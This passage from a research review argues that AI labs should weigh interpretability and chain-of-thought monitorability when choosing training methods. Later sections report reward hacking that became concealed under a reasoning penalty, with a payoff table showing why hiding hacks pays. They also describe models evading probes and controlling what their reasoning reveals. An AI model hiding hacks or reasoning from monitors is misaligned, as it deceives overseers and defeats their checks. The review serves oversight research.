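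As Drori says, these results are a problem for the pruning method rather than for sparse training. Drori set the removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average activations. Using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task. The criticism of pruning applies more to the 16-fold figure, which depends on pruning both the sparse and the dense model, than to the bracket predictions, which Gao and colleagues tested on an unpruned model. A commenter on Drori's post suggests switching off random or adversarially chosen sets of the nodes outside a circuit, to keep pruning from selecting removals whose errors happen to cancel out.

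### Adding sparsity after training

It may be possible to get sparse connections without training a model from scratch. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces each weight matrix W of GPT-2 Small with a product of two sparse matrices, W ≈ AB. Each unit between A and B reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, so researchers can switch it on or off like a neuron.

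The decomposed GPT-2 had a loss of 3.44 after its nonzero values were fine-tuned, and a sparse model pretrained with the same number of nonzero weights had a loss of 3.45. The decomposition used 20.6 million tokens and the pretraining used 2.9 billion, but the 20.6 million excludes the text GPT-2 was originally trained on.

Circuits from the two models were similar in size on two tasks. On the other two, including the Alice-and-Bob task, removing the sparse-pretrained model's circuit did little harm or even helped, so the circuit wasn't necessary. These results don't contradict what Gao and colleagues found on their own tasks. Only about 68% of the sparse-pretrained model's weights were zero, and it had no activation sparsity. Yan and colleagues also chose nodes by ranking their estimated importance, and Gao and colleagues had found that this kind of ranking gives much larger circuits than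 learned switches do.

Dense models may also be less tangled than researchers have assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the MLP neurons of ordinary language models form as sparse a feature basis as SAEs do, and trace circuits directly in those neurons. If dense models already have fairly compact neuron circuits, the benefit of sparse pretraining has to be measured against those circuits.

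### Explaining single weights

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided pruning by studying one weight at a time in the full model. They set the weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'".

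To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applies. This had to undo at least 75% of the damage from removing it, while restoring the weight everywhere else could undo no more than 25%. The rule also couldn't apply to more than half of the text. The strictest version of the test required a weight to pass reliably across ten new samples of text. The table shows the percentage of nonzero MLP weights that passed:

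| Model | Same text | New text | Reliably, on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Dense, Pythia-70M | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The best comparison is between the two story models, which Drori trained with the same architecture. The gap between them grew from less than twofold on the original text to more than sixfold on the strictest test. When other language models wrote the rules, the percentages changed by up to about 30 points, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

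Most of the sparse model's advantage still comes from its zero weights. About 98 of every 100 of its weights are zero, which leaves about 2 to explain, and the method explains about 0.2 of them. The dense model has 100 to explain, and the method explains 1.5. The dense model therefore has more explained weights, but it also has about 98 unexplained ones, compared with fewer than 2 in the sparse model.

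The rules describe when a weight matters, not what it does. They are Python tests on nearby tokens, so they can't express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person", and some weights may have failed for that reason. Single weights can still add detail to a neuron's description. One neuron in the Python model appears to detect numbers, but its nine input weights have separate rules, including some for one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

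### Sparse activations and where features can hide

Changing the activation function takes less compute. Elhage and colleagues introduced the softmax linear unit (SoLU) in 2022. It multiplies each activation by its softmax weight, so large activations suppress small ones. For example, activations of (4, 1, 0, 0) become about (3.68, 0.05, 0, 0). Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim write that SoLU increases the share of neurons with one understandable meaning without harming performance.

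However, the second neuron still has an activation of 0.05, which a later layer with large weights can use. A person who looks only at strong activations would miss it. *Sparse Transformer* notes that lower activations under SoLU can mask polysemantic neurons instead of removing them.

That paper uses a hard limit, so its main model, a five-layer transformer trained on children's stories, keeps only the eight largest activations in each MLP layer and sets the rest to zero. In the test where a language model describes a neuron and then predicts when it fires, its neurons scored 0.866. An ordinary model with the same loss scored 0.605, and one with the same number of neurons scored 0.667, so most of the gain came from the limit rather than the width. The paper also reports circuits for 15 further prompts. The median circuit had 12 neurons, and 14 of the 15 reproduced at least 95% of the model's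 probability for the next token with 50 or fewer neurons.

The sparse model needed eight times as many MLP neurons as the ordinary model to reach the same loss. Very wide, very sparse models also wasted capacity, with 22.9% of neurons never firing at twice the width of the main model. When the researchers trained a smaller dense layer to imitate a sparse one, each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons.

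The hard limit keeps the model from encoding features in weak MLP activations, but features could still mix in the attention heads or the residual stream, which the limit doesn't cover. The interpretability score covers only MLP neurons, so it wouldn't detect this mixing.

For image models, *Sparse CLIP* (2026) trains CLIP with sparse outputs and reports comparable performance. It expands the output from 768 dimensions to about 55,000, which adds 14% to the parameters of the larger vision network and uses much more memory. The paper leaves open whether its performance gains come from sparsity or from the extra parameters.

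### Sparse experts

Many large language models already have a form of sparsity, called mixture of experts, that developers adopted to save compute. Each MLP layer consists of many smaller networks, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, adapted the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues to this design. Networks with experts had less superposition than dense networks with the same total number of parameters, and superposition fell as the number of experts grew. Features assigned to different experts can't interfere with each other. But less superposition doesn't by itself make neurons easy to interpret. The dense networks also reconstructed their inputs better, with a loss about 0.03 to 0.08 lower, though this gap narrowed with more experts.

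Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, tested neurons in 12 real language models. They trained probes to recognise 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and pieces of code, from 1 to 64 neurons. In mixture-of-experts models, a single neuron often did nearly as well as many, while dense models usually needed more. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters on each token, did better than the dense OLMo-7B, which uses all of its parameters. Models that used a smaller fraction of their experts also tended to do better.

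The method favors models with experts in two ways. The researchers tried every expert in every layer and kept the best, so these models had many more chances to produce a good neuron. They also tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it. They had balanced the examples beforehand, but the router could upset that balance. If 90% of an expert's tokens contain the concept, a probe that always answers "yes" gets an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.95, compared with 0.67 on balanced examples. Reporting this constant probe's score for each expert would show how much of the gap comes from the neurons and how much from the router.

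### Layers with labelled concepts

Sparsity makes a model simpler but doesn't determine what its parts mean. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model to use named concepts. Their company, Guide Labs, built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and labelled over a trillion tokens of text with them. The company then placed a concept layer between the transformer and the output of its 8-billion-parameter diffusion model, Steerling-8B.

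The layer splits the final representation into labelled concepts, concepts the model learns without labels, and a remainder. Since the output is linear, the score of each possible token is exactly the sum of their contributions. Training rewards the model for predicting text, detecting the labelled concepts, keeping the labelled and unlabelled parts independent, and making the remainder small.

The concept layer makes up about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. In smaller experiments with and without it, Madsen and colleagues found that it changed the relationship between compute and loss only slightly, and that all four of their interpretability measures improved with scale. On benchmarks, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average score of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Those models also differ in data and design, so the comparison doesn't isolate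 the concept layer's effect on performance. The method also requires labelling the text, which is extra work that the parameter count doesn't include.

Concepts accounted for about 88% of the total size of the contributions in Steerling-8B, but this figure includes unlabelled concepts. For example, if labelled concepts contribute 2 to a token's score, unlabelled concepts 5 and the remainder 1, the figure is still about 88%, even though labelled concepts make up only a quarter of the total. The explanation also covers only the end of the network, so it can show that a concept raised a token's score, but not how the transformer detected the concept.

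### Do clear features cost accuracy?

Researchers often assume that monosemantic features make a model less accurate. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, tested this with a standard contrastive network, the same network with an SAE on top, and a network trained with non-negative outputs. They froze the features, trained a linear classifier on them and measured its accuracy on ImageNet-100, in per cent:

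| Features | Clean data | 90% of training labels wrong | Strong noise in test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard contrastive | 66.8 | 34.5 | 28.9 |
| With an SAE | 66.1 | 45.7 | 30.7 |
| Non-negative | 66.8 | 48.1 | 33.3 |

The more monosemantic features were much more robust to wrong labels, with almost the same accuracy on clean data. On CIFAR-100, the non-negative network was 1.8 points less accurate with clean labels but 9.6 points more accurate when 90% of the labels were wrong. The gains on noisy images were smaller. In a separate test of fine-tuning with only 10% of the labels, keeping the features non-negative raised accuracy by 3.9 points.

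This is good evidence that clearer features needn't reduce accuracy in image classification, but weaker evidence that the robustness comes from single neurons having clear meanings. Rotating the features would remove those meanings without changing the predictions of a linear classifier trained by plain gradient descent from zero. The benefit for such a classifier would therefore have to come from something that rotation preserves, such as the distances between pictures of different classes. Zhang and colleagues attribute the robustness to monosemantic features separating the classes better, which makes a classifier less likely to fit the wrong labels.

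## Using interpretability as a criterion for how frontier models are trained

If a model can have clear features without losing accuracy, a developer choosing between two training methods can consider which will produce the more interpretable model. The proposal is to use that method when both give similar capability. If the more interpretable method produces a less capable model or is more expensive, the developer would decide in advance how much capability to give up or how much extra to spend.

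Any performance lost by choosing a more interpretable training method is best measured in compute, because closing a small gap in loss can take a lot of it. Suppose the part of the loss that training can still remove is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is the compute. A method that leaves this part 1% higher needs 1.01^(1/0.05), or about 1.22, times as much compute to catch up. A laboratory willing to use only 10% more compute would reject it.

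The closest published recommendation concerns models' written reasoning, not their activations. Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, and developers use other models to check this text for signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends that frontier developers consider how their decisions affect this monitoring. Its co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Mark Chen.

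OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, published in December 2025, reports that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one and is easier to monitor, although it uses more compute. This trade-off concerns which model to deploy, but a laboratory could also weigh the extra compute a training method needs against how much easier it makes the model to interpret.

### Where a laboratory has a choice

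Laboratories have the least freedom to choose an objective for its interpretability during pretraining, because replacing next-token prediction would risk their most expensive stage on a less tested loss. It is easier to keep next-token prediction and add to it, as Guide Labs did with its concept layer.

The same criterion could apply to architecture, although architecture isn't part of the training objective. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", running the same layers several times before producing a token. This lets the model do more of its reasoning in activations, which text-only monitoring can't detect.

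After pretraining, a laboratory has more options, and each is cheaper to try. It can use SFT, reinforcement learning or both, take its examples from people or models, distil from a teacher, and decide what the grader sees when it assigns a reward.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) gives fairly direct evidence that such training choices affect how well interpretability tools work. A model organism is a model deliberately given a known quirk to test whether tools can find it. The paper compared models that had acquired the same quirk through different training methods or data. The tools included steering, the logit lens (which reads a middle layer as if it were the last), and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations). How well they worked depended strongly on how the model had acquired the quirk.

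In one comparison, two sets of models showed the same quirk, about military submarines, at matched rates. One set learned it from text from an outside source and the other from synthetic text. The models trained on synthetic text were harder to interpret with every tool, although the size of the gap varied a lot. Since the behaviour was matched, nobody could have seen this difference from the outputs. However, the difference came from the training data rather than the loss.

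### The case for giving readability some weight

AI labs already choose between training methods. If they ignore interpretability when choosing, how interpretable a model is will depend on decisions made for other reasons. Madsen and colleagues criticise the usual practice of training the most capable model possible and then trying to explain it, "as if training were a law of nature".

The argument is easiest to accept when two methods are about equally capable, because choosing the more interpretable one then gives up little or nothing. Such cases may be common. Colin and colleagues found no reliable relationship between capability and interpretability in the six vision models they compared, although six models are too few to rule out a trade-off.

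Laboratories also depend on being able to read their models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls monitorability a core pillar of the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. A method that makes a model more capable but harder to monitor therefore weakens part of the argument for deploying it, even if benchmarks don't show the problem.

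Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability and that scrutability must not be sacrificed for capability. On that view, a laboratory shouldn't be free to decide that readability requires giving up too much. The proposal here is weaker, since it lets a laboratory reject a readable method as long as it said beforehand how much it would give up for readability.

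### Can unreliable measures guide the choice?

Untrained networks can get good interpretability scores, and two SAEs trained on the same model can find different features. A laboratory that relied on such measures might make sacrifices for readability without getting it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a review, also warns that incorrect or incomplete interpretations can create misleading confidence in a model's safety, a risk that Barez and colleagues include in their survey.

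However, choosing between training methods only requires ranking them, and a noisy measure can often do that. Suppose that method B is truly more readable than method A by one standard deviation across training runs. B will score higher 76% of the time with one run of each method, and its average score will be higher 92% of the time with four runs of each. If the methods are equally capable, choosing the wrong one is also little worse than ignoring readability.

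More runs don't help if the measure is biased towards one method. For example, a score that counts shared word forms as mixed concepts could favour the same objective every time. The best protection is to use several measures with different weaknesses and check whether they agree. In the submarine comparison, they agreed on the direction of the effect, and a laboratory choosing between those two data sources wouldn't need to know its exact size.

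Ranking two models by interpretability can't establish that either is safe. The more interpretable model may still be almost entirely opaque, so a safety case that used the ranking would also need separate evidence of how much researchers can find in the model.

### The cost at frontier scale

Training frontier models with Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse method would be far too expensive to be realistic. The 2026 review raises the broader possibility that the resources needed to interpret models could grow faster than the models' capabilities, making future systems too difficult to understand fully.

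The main opposing evidence comes from Guide Labs. Madsen and colleagues compared models with and without a concept layer over a thousandfold range of compute, using both next-token prediction and diffusion. They report a small, fixed offset in the compute-optimal scaling exponents and conclude that the penalty doesn't grow with scale. They also calculate that the layer would make up less than 1% of a frontier model's parameters.

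The offset's effect on a larger model depends on which exponent shifts. Compute-optimal exponents usually describe how model size and the amount of data should grow with compute, and a shift in those needn't widen the gap in loss. A shift in the exponent of the loss itself would widen it as compute grows. With a shift of 0.01, the gap in the removable part of the loss would grow by 7% over a thousandfold increase in compute and by 15% over a millionfold one. Small-scale experiments could easily miss a shift of that size, so a laboratory would need to measure the loss gap directly at several scales.

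The interpretability results from Guide Labs also warrant some caution, because three of the four measures that improved with scale closely follow terms in the training loss, and more compute should improve what training directly rewards. An outside test, such as whether people can use the concepts to predict the model's mistakes, would be more convincing.

The cost objection is weaker for choices made after pretraining. Changing where the fine-tuning data comes from or hiding the chain of thought from a grader may take almost no extra compute, although either change could affect capability. A laboratory could use interpretability as a criterion for these choices even if it found every pretraining method that yields more readable models too expensive.

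### Better tools might read any model

An SAE can undo a rotation that makes single neurons unreadable, and later tools may overcome other obstacles. Barez and colleagues describe research that uses AI to automate interpretability or trains models to explain themselves. If such tools soon work on any model, a laboratory that makes sacrifices for readability now could later get it without them.

The value of choosing the more readable of two candidate models depends on when better interpretability tools arrive. Suppose readability is worth B to a laboratory over the life of a model, and new tools will make both models equally readable in time with probability q. The expected value of choosing the more readable one is then (1 − q)B. If q = 0.7, the choice is still worthwhile as long as the laboratory gives up no more than 30% of B in other benefits. The laboratory also needs to read the model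 when it decides whether to deploy it, and a tool invented a year later can't help with that decision.

Tools also can't recover information that a model doesn't contain. If a classifier has discarded information about whether a dog was fluffy, no probe can recover it. But if a training method keeps the information and only mixes features across neurons, better tools are a more plausible substitute for changing the method.

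The British government's AI Security Institute concludes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that other methods can't yet fully replace visible written reasoning.

### Readable features may miss what matters

A model can have thousands of clear features for dogs, dates and quotation marks while the mechanism behind a dangerous behaviour remains obscure, and this would barely affect an average interpretability score. If researchers can describe 9,000 of 10,000 features in one model and 9,500 of 10,000 in another, the second model scores higher, but the 500 features they can't describe may include the ones that control deception. Barez and colleagues say it isn't clear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable and sufficient for the most serious failures.

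A laboratory can compare training methods by measuring whether researchers find what they are looking for in the resulting models. For example, it could plant a hidden behaviour in models trained by each method, then ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. Each method's score would be the share of audits that succeed. A method would get no credit for clear features that don't help auditors find the behaviour.

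But the stage at which the laboratory plants a behaviour can affect the result. *The Model Organism Lottery* found signs that quirks built into ordinary post-training are harder to detect than quirks added afterwards, although the logit lens gave one exception, for a quirk about Italian food. Auditors who do well on behaviours added at the end might therefore do worse on behaviours that arise during normal training. The laboratory should plant the behaviours in the same stage of training that it is trying to compare.

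Even then, a behaviour that arises by itself may differ from any that researchers think to plant, so audits only narrow the gap between readable features and important ones.

### When a penalty reached the written reasoning

A laboratory that can score a model's readability may be tempted to train the model to improve that score. A small training run at Google shows how this can go wrong. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from the model's safety card.

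Google found that a penalty in an existing small run, which was not part of any production model, had accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. The penalty was meant to discourage shortcuts. The run involved reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly.

During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but characteristics of the solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who tracked only the hacking-related terms would have thought the penalty was working.

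If the 26% reflects growth in the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46, while hacks that the model mentioned would have fallen by about a tenth, from 89 to 80. These figures are approximate because the characteristics are signs of hacking rather than a direct count.

A simple example shows why training could have this effect. Suppose that a hack earns an extra reward of 1 and the model loses 2 if the grader notices. The grader notices 80% of hacks that the reasoning mentions, but only 30% of those it has to find in the solution. The expected gains are:

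| What the model does | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Doesn't hack | 0 |
| Hacks and mentions it | 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6 |
| Hacks without mentioning it | 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.4 |

If the grader can see the reasoning, the model does best by continuing to hack and leaving the hacks out of its reasoning. If the grader can't see the reasoning, a hack has the same expected gain of 0.4 whether or not the reasoning mentions it. The model still benefits from hacking but not from hiding it, so a monitor outside the training process can still catch the hacks. The way to reduce the hacking itself is to use a grader that finds more hacks in the solutions.

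Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline, rather than reinforcement learning in general. The runs were small, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a frontier model.

All these measurements are of text that the model wrote, so they don't show that its neurons became more polysemantic, its probes less accurate or its circuits larger. Similarly, training against a fixed probe on activations can stop the probe from detecting a harmful behaviour without removing the behaviour. However, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that continually updating the probes reduced the behaviour and kept it detectable.

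### What each stage of training does to written reasoning

Written reasoning has become harder to rely on even without an accidental penalty. In pre-deployment tests, UK AISI found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. But the institute tests fully trained models, so its results can't easily show which stage of training is responsible.

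OpenAI's November 2026 study looked at the stages separately, using two stand-ins for monitorability. One is how well a model can solve problems without writing any reasoning. A model that needs the written steps has to put useful information in them that a monitor can read. The other is how well a model can control its written reasoning, for example by leaving something out when told to. A model with more control is better able to hide its intentions, though it won't necessarily do so.

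OpenAI found that better pretraining, measured by lower perplexity in the base model, improved a model's ability to reason without writing the reasoning down. Perplexity is the exponential of the average next-token loss, so reducing the loss from 2.0 to 1.9 lowers perplexity from 7.4 to 6.7. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation and asks all frontier laboratories to publish the relationship for their own models.

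This is a problem for the proposal because the purpose of pretraining is to lower perplexity. A laboratory can't get a better base model without some extra unwritten reasoning. Comparing methods at equal capability also hides much of the effect, since equally capable models usually have similar perplexities. The criterion can still help with the other causes of unwritten reasoning. OpenAI found that some architectural changes also improve it, so a laboratory could compare unwritten reasoning across architectures that reach the same perplexity.

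The results for reinforcement learning have changed over time:

- In December 2025, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning at the scale it then used did not meaningfully reduce monitorability.
- In March 2026, OpenAI found that control over written reasoning increased with model size but fell quickly with more post-training and longer reasoning.
- In November 2026, it found that reinforcement learning and training on text generated by models can both increase this control.

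These results needn't contradict each other, because the models and the training differed, and the latest finding shows only what can happen, not what always happens. But a laboratory can't rely on a general rule such as "more reinforcement learning is safer" or its opposite, so it has to measure the effect of the particular rewards and data it plans to use.

Measurements can also come too late. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its reasoning than any current model, but that nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark that revealed it didn't yet exist.

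Neither of OpenAI's proxies measures how readable a model's activations are. When a model does more of its reasoning without writing it down, researchers have more to find in the activations, but it may be easy or hard to find. A training method could make the written reasoning less informative and the features clearer, or do the opposite, so written reasoning and activations need separate readability scores.

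### Choosing between methods and training against a score

If a lab uses a readability score only to compare two finished models and choose a training method, the score doesn't affect how either model is trained. If the lab adds the score to the loss, each training step changes the model in whatever way improves the score. This is much more likely to raise the score without making the model easier to understand.

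Choosing a training method by its interpretability score isn't completely safe either, because the best score is usually partly luck. If ten methods produce equally interpretable models and their scores differ only by chance, the highest score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true value. With 100 methods, it will be about 2.5 above. The same thing can happen over several generations of models if developers keep the changes that raise the score they already use. Retesting the winning method with a measure that wasn't used to choose it removes the effect of luck and may show that the method improved only the original score.

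Researchers disagree about whether to use interpretability in training itself, and not only to choose how models are trained. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz warned in 2025 that models trained against interpretability tools may learn to evade them without behaving any better. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has called for more experiments on both the benefits and the risks, and *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* agrees with him. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) is more openly in favour and proposes using interpretability to characterise post-training data and shape the learning signal.

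Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose training for readable reasoning without a monitor in the loop. Their method adds a stage after ordinary training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own answer. The quantity is mutual information:

I(reasoning; answer) = H(answer) − H(answer | reasoning)

where H is uncertainty, measured here in bits. Suppose that a model gives a safe or an unsafe answer equally often, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. If someone who has read the reasoning can be 90% sure which it will be, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, and the reasoning supplies 0.53 bits.

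Bakker and Anwar tested this on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, through compression, training against a monitor, or fine-tuning on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three. In models with undamaged reasoning, the extra stage helped monitors and probes predict unsafe answers.

The results are encouraging, but with more training, models might score well on the objective without giving readable explanations of how they reach their answers. Translating the reasoning into a private code wouldn't change its mutual information with the answer, much as rotating a representation doesn't change a contrastive loss. Reasoning that only stated the answer would also get the highest possible score without explaining how the model reached it. The monitors' improved predictions suggest that the models did not switch to an unreadable code in these experiments. A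 laboratory using the method would still need other measures to check that the reasoning stayed readable.

### A test that a laboratory could run

A laboratory choosing between two post-training methods could train at least four copies of the same base model with each, using the same prompts and similar amounts of compute. Before seeing any scores, it would state how much extra compute it is willing to use for a more readable model, and how large an improvement in readability would justify using that much.

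The laboratory would train each set until the models reached the same average capability, then record the compute used. Suppose it will accept up to 10% more compute for a more readable model, and B needs 6% more than A. B is then within the limit, and the laboratory would still have to determine whether it is more readable.

To answer that, the laboratory could divide its measures into two groups. Developers could use one group while improving the methods. A separate team would keep the other group secret until the comparison, and no training run would use it as a reward, a penalty or a reason to stop early.

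The secret group could test internals with audits for planted behaviours, probes with control tasks, and interventions on the features that auditors identify. For written reasoning, the laboratory could start from OpenAI's public suite. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of the suite's datasets and the code for its main metric, g-mean², which multiplies the share of bad cases that a monitor catches by the share of good cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0. Public datasets can leak into training text, so the secret group would need new examples in the same format.

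The laboratory would need to run a fairly large number of audits. If auditors found the planted behaviour in 14 of 40 audits with A and 24 of 40 with B, the difference would be 25 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 46. This interval assumes that the audits are independent, but audits of the same trained model tend to succeed or fail together, so the real uncertainty would be larger. The laboratory should also check that auditors succeed more often on most of B's training runs than on most of A's.

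The laboratory would adopt B if it was affordable and did better by the stated margin on the secret measures. If the measures disagreed, the laboratory would have no good reason to pay extra and could choose based on cost. It would then repeat a reduced version of the test on a larger model before the final training run, because an objective's effect can reverse with model size, as iBOT's effect on patch matching did in vision transformers.

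Publishing the price, the compute and the scores would let other laboratories check the result, and might make it easier for them to accept similar costs. But once developers have seen the secret measures, they can design for them, so the next comparison needs new ones. The laboratory should also keep the losing models. If someone later invents a better measure, as happened with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the laboratory can then check whether it made the right choice.
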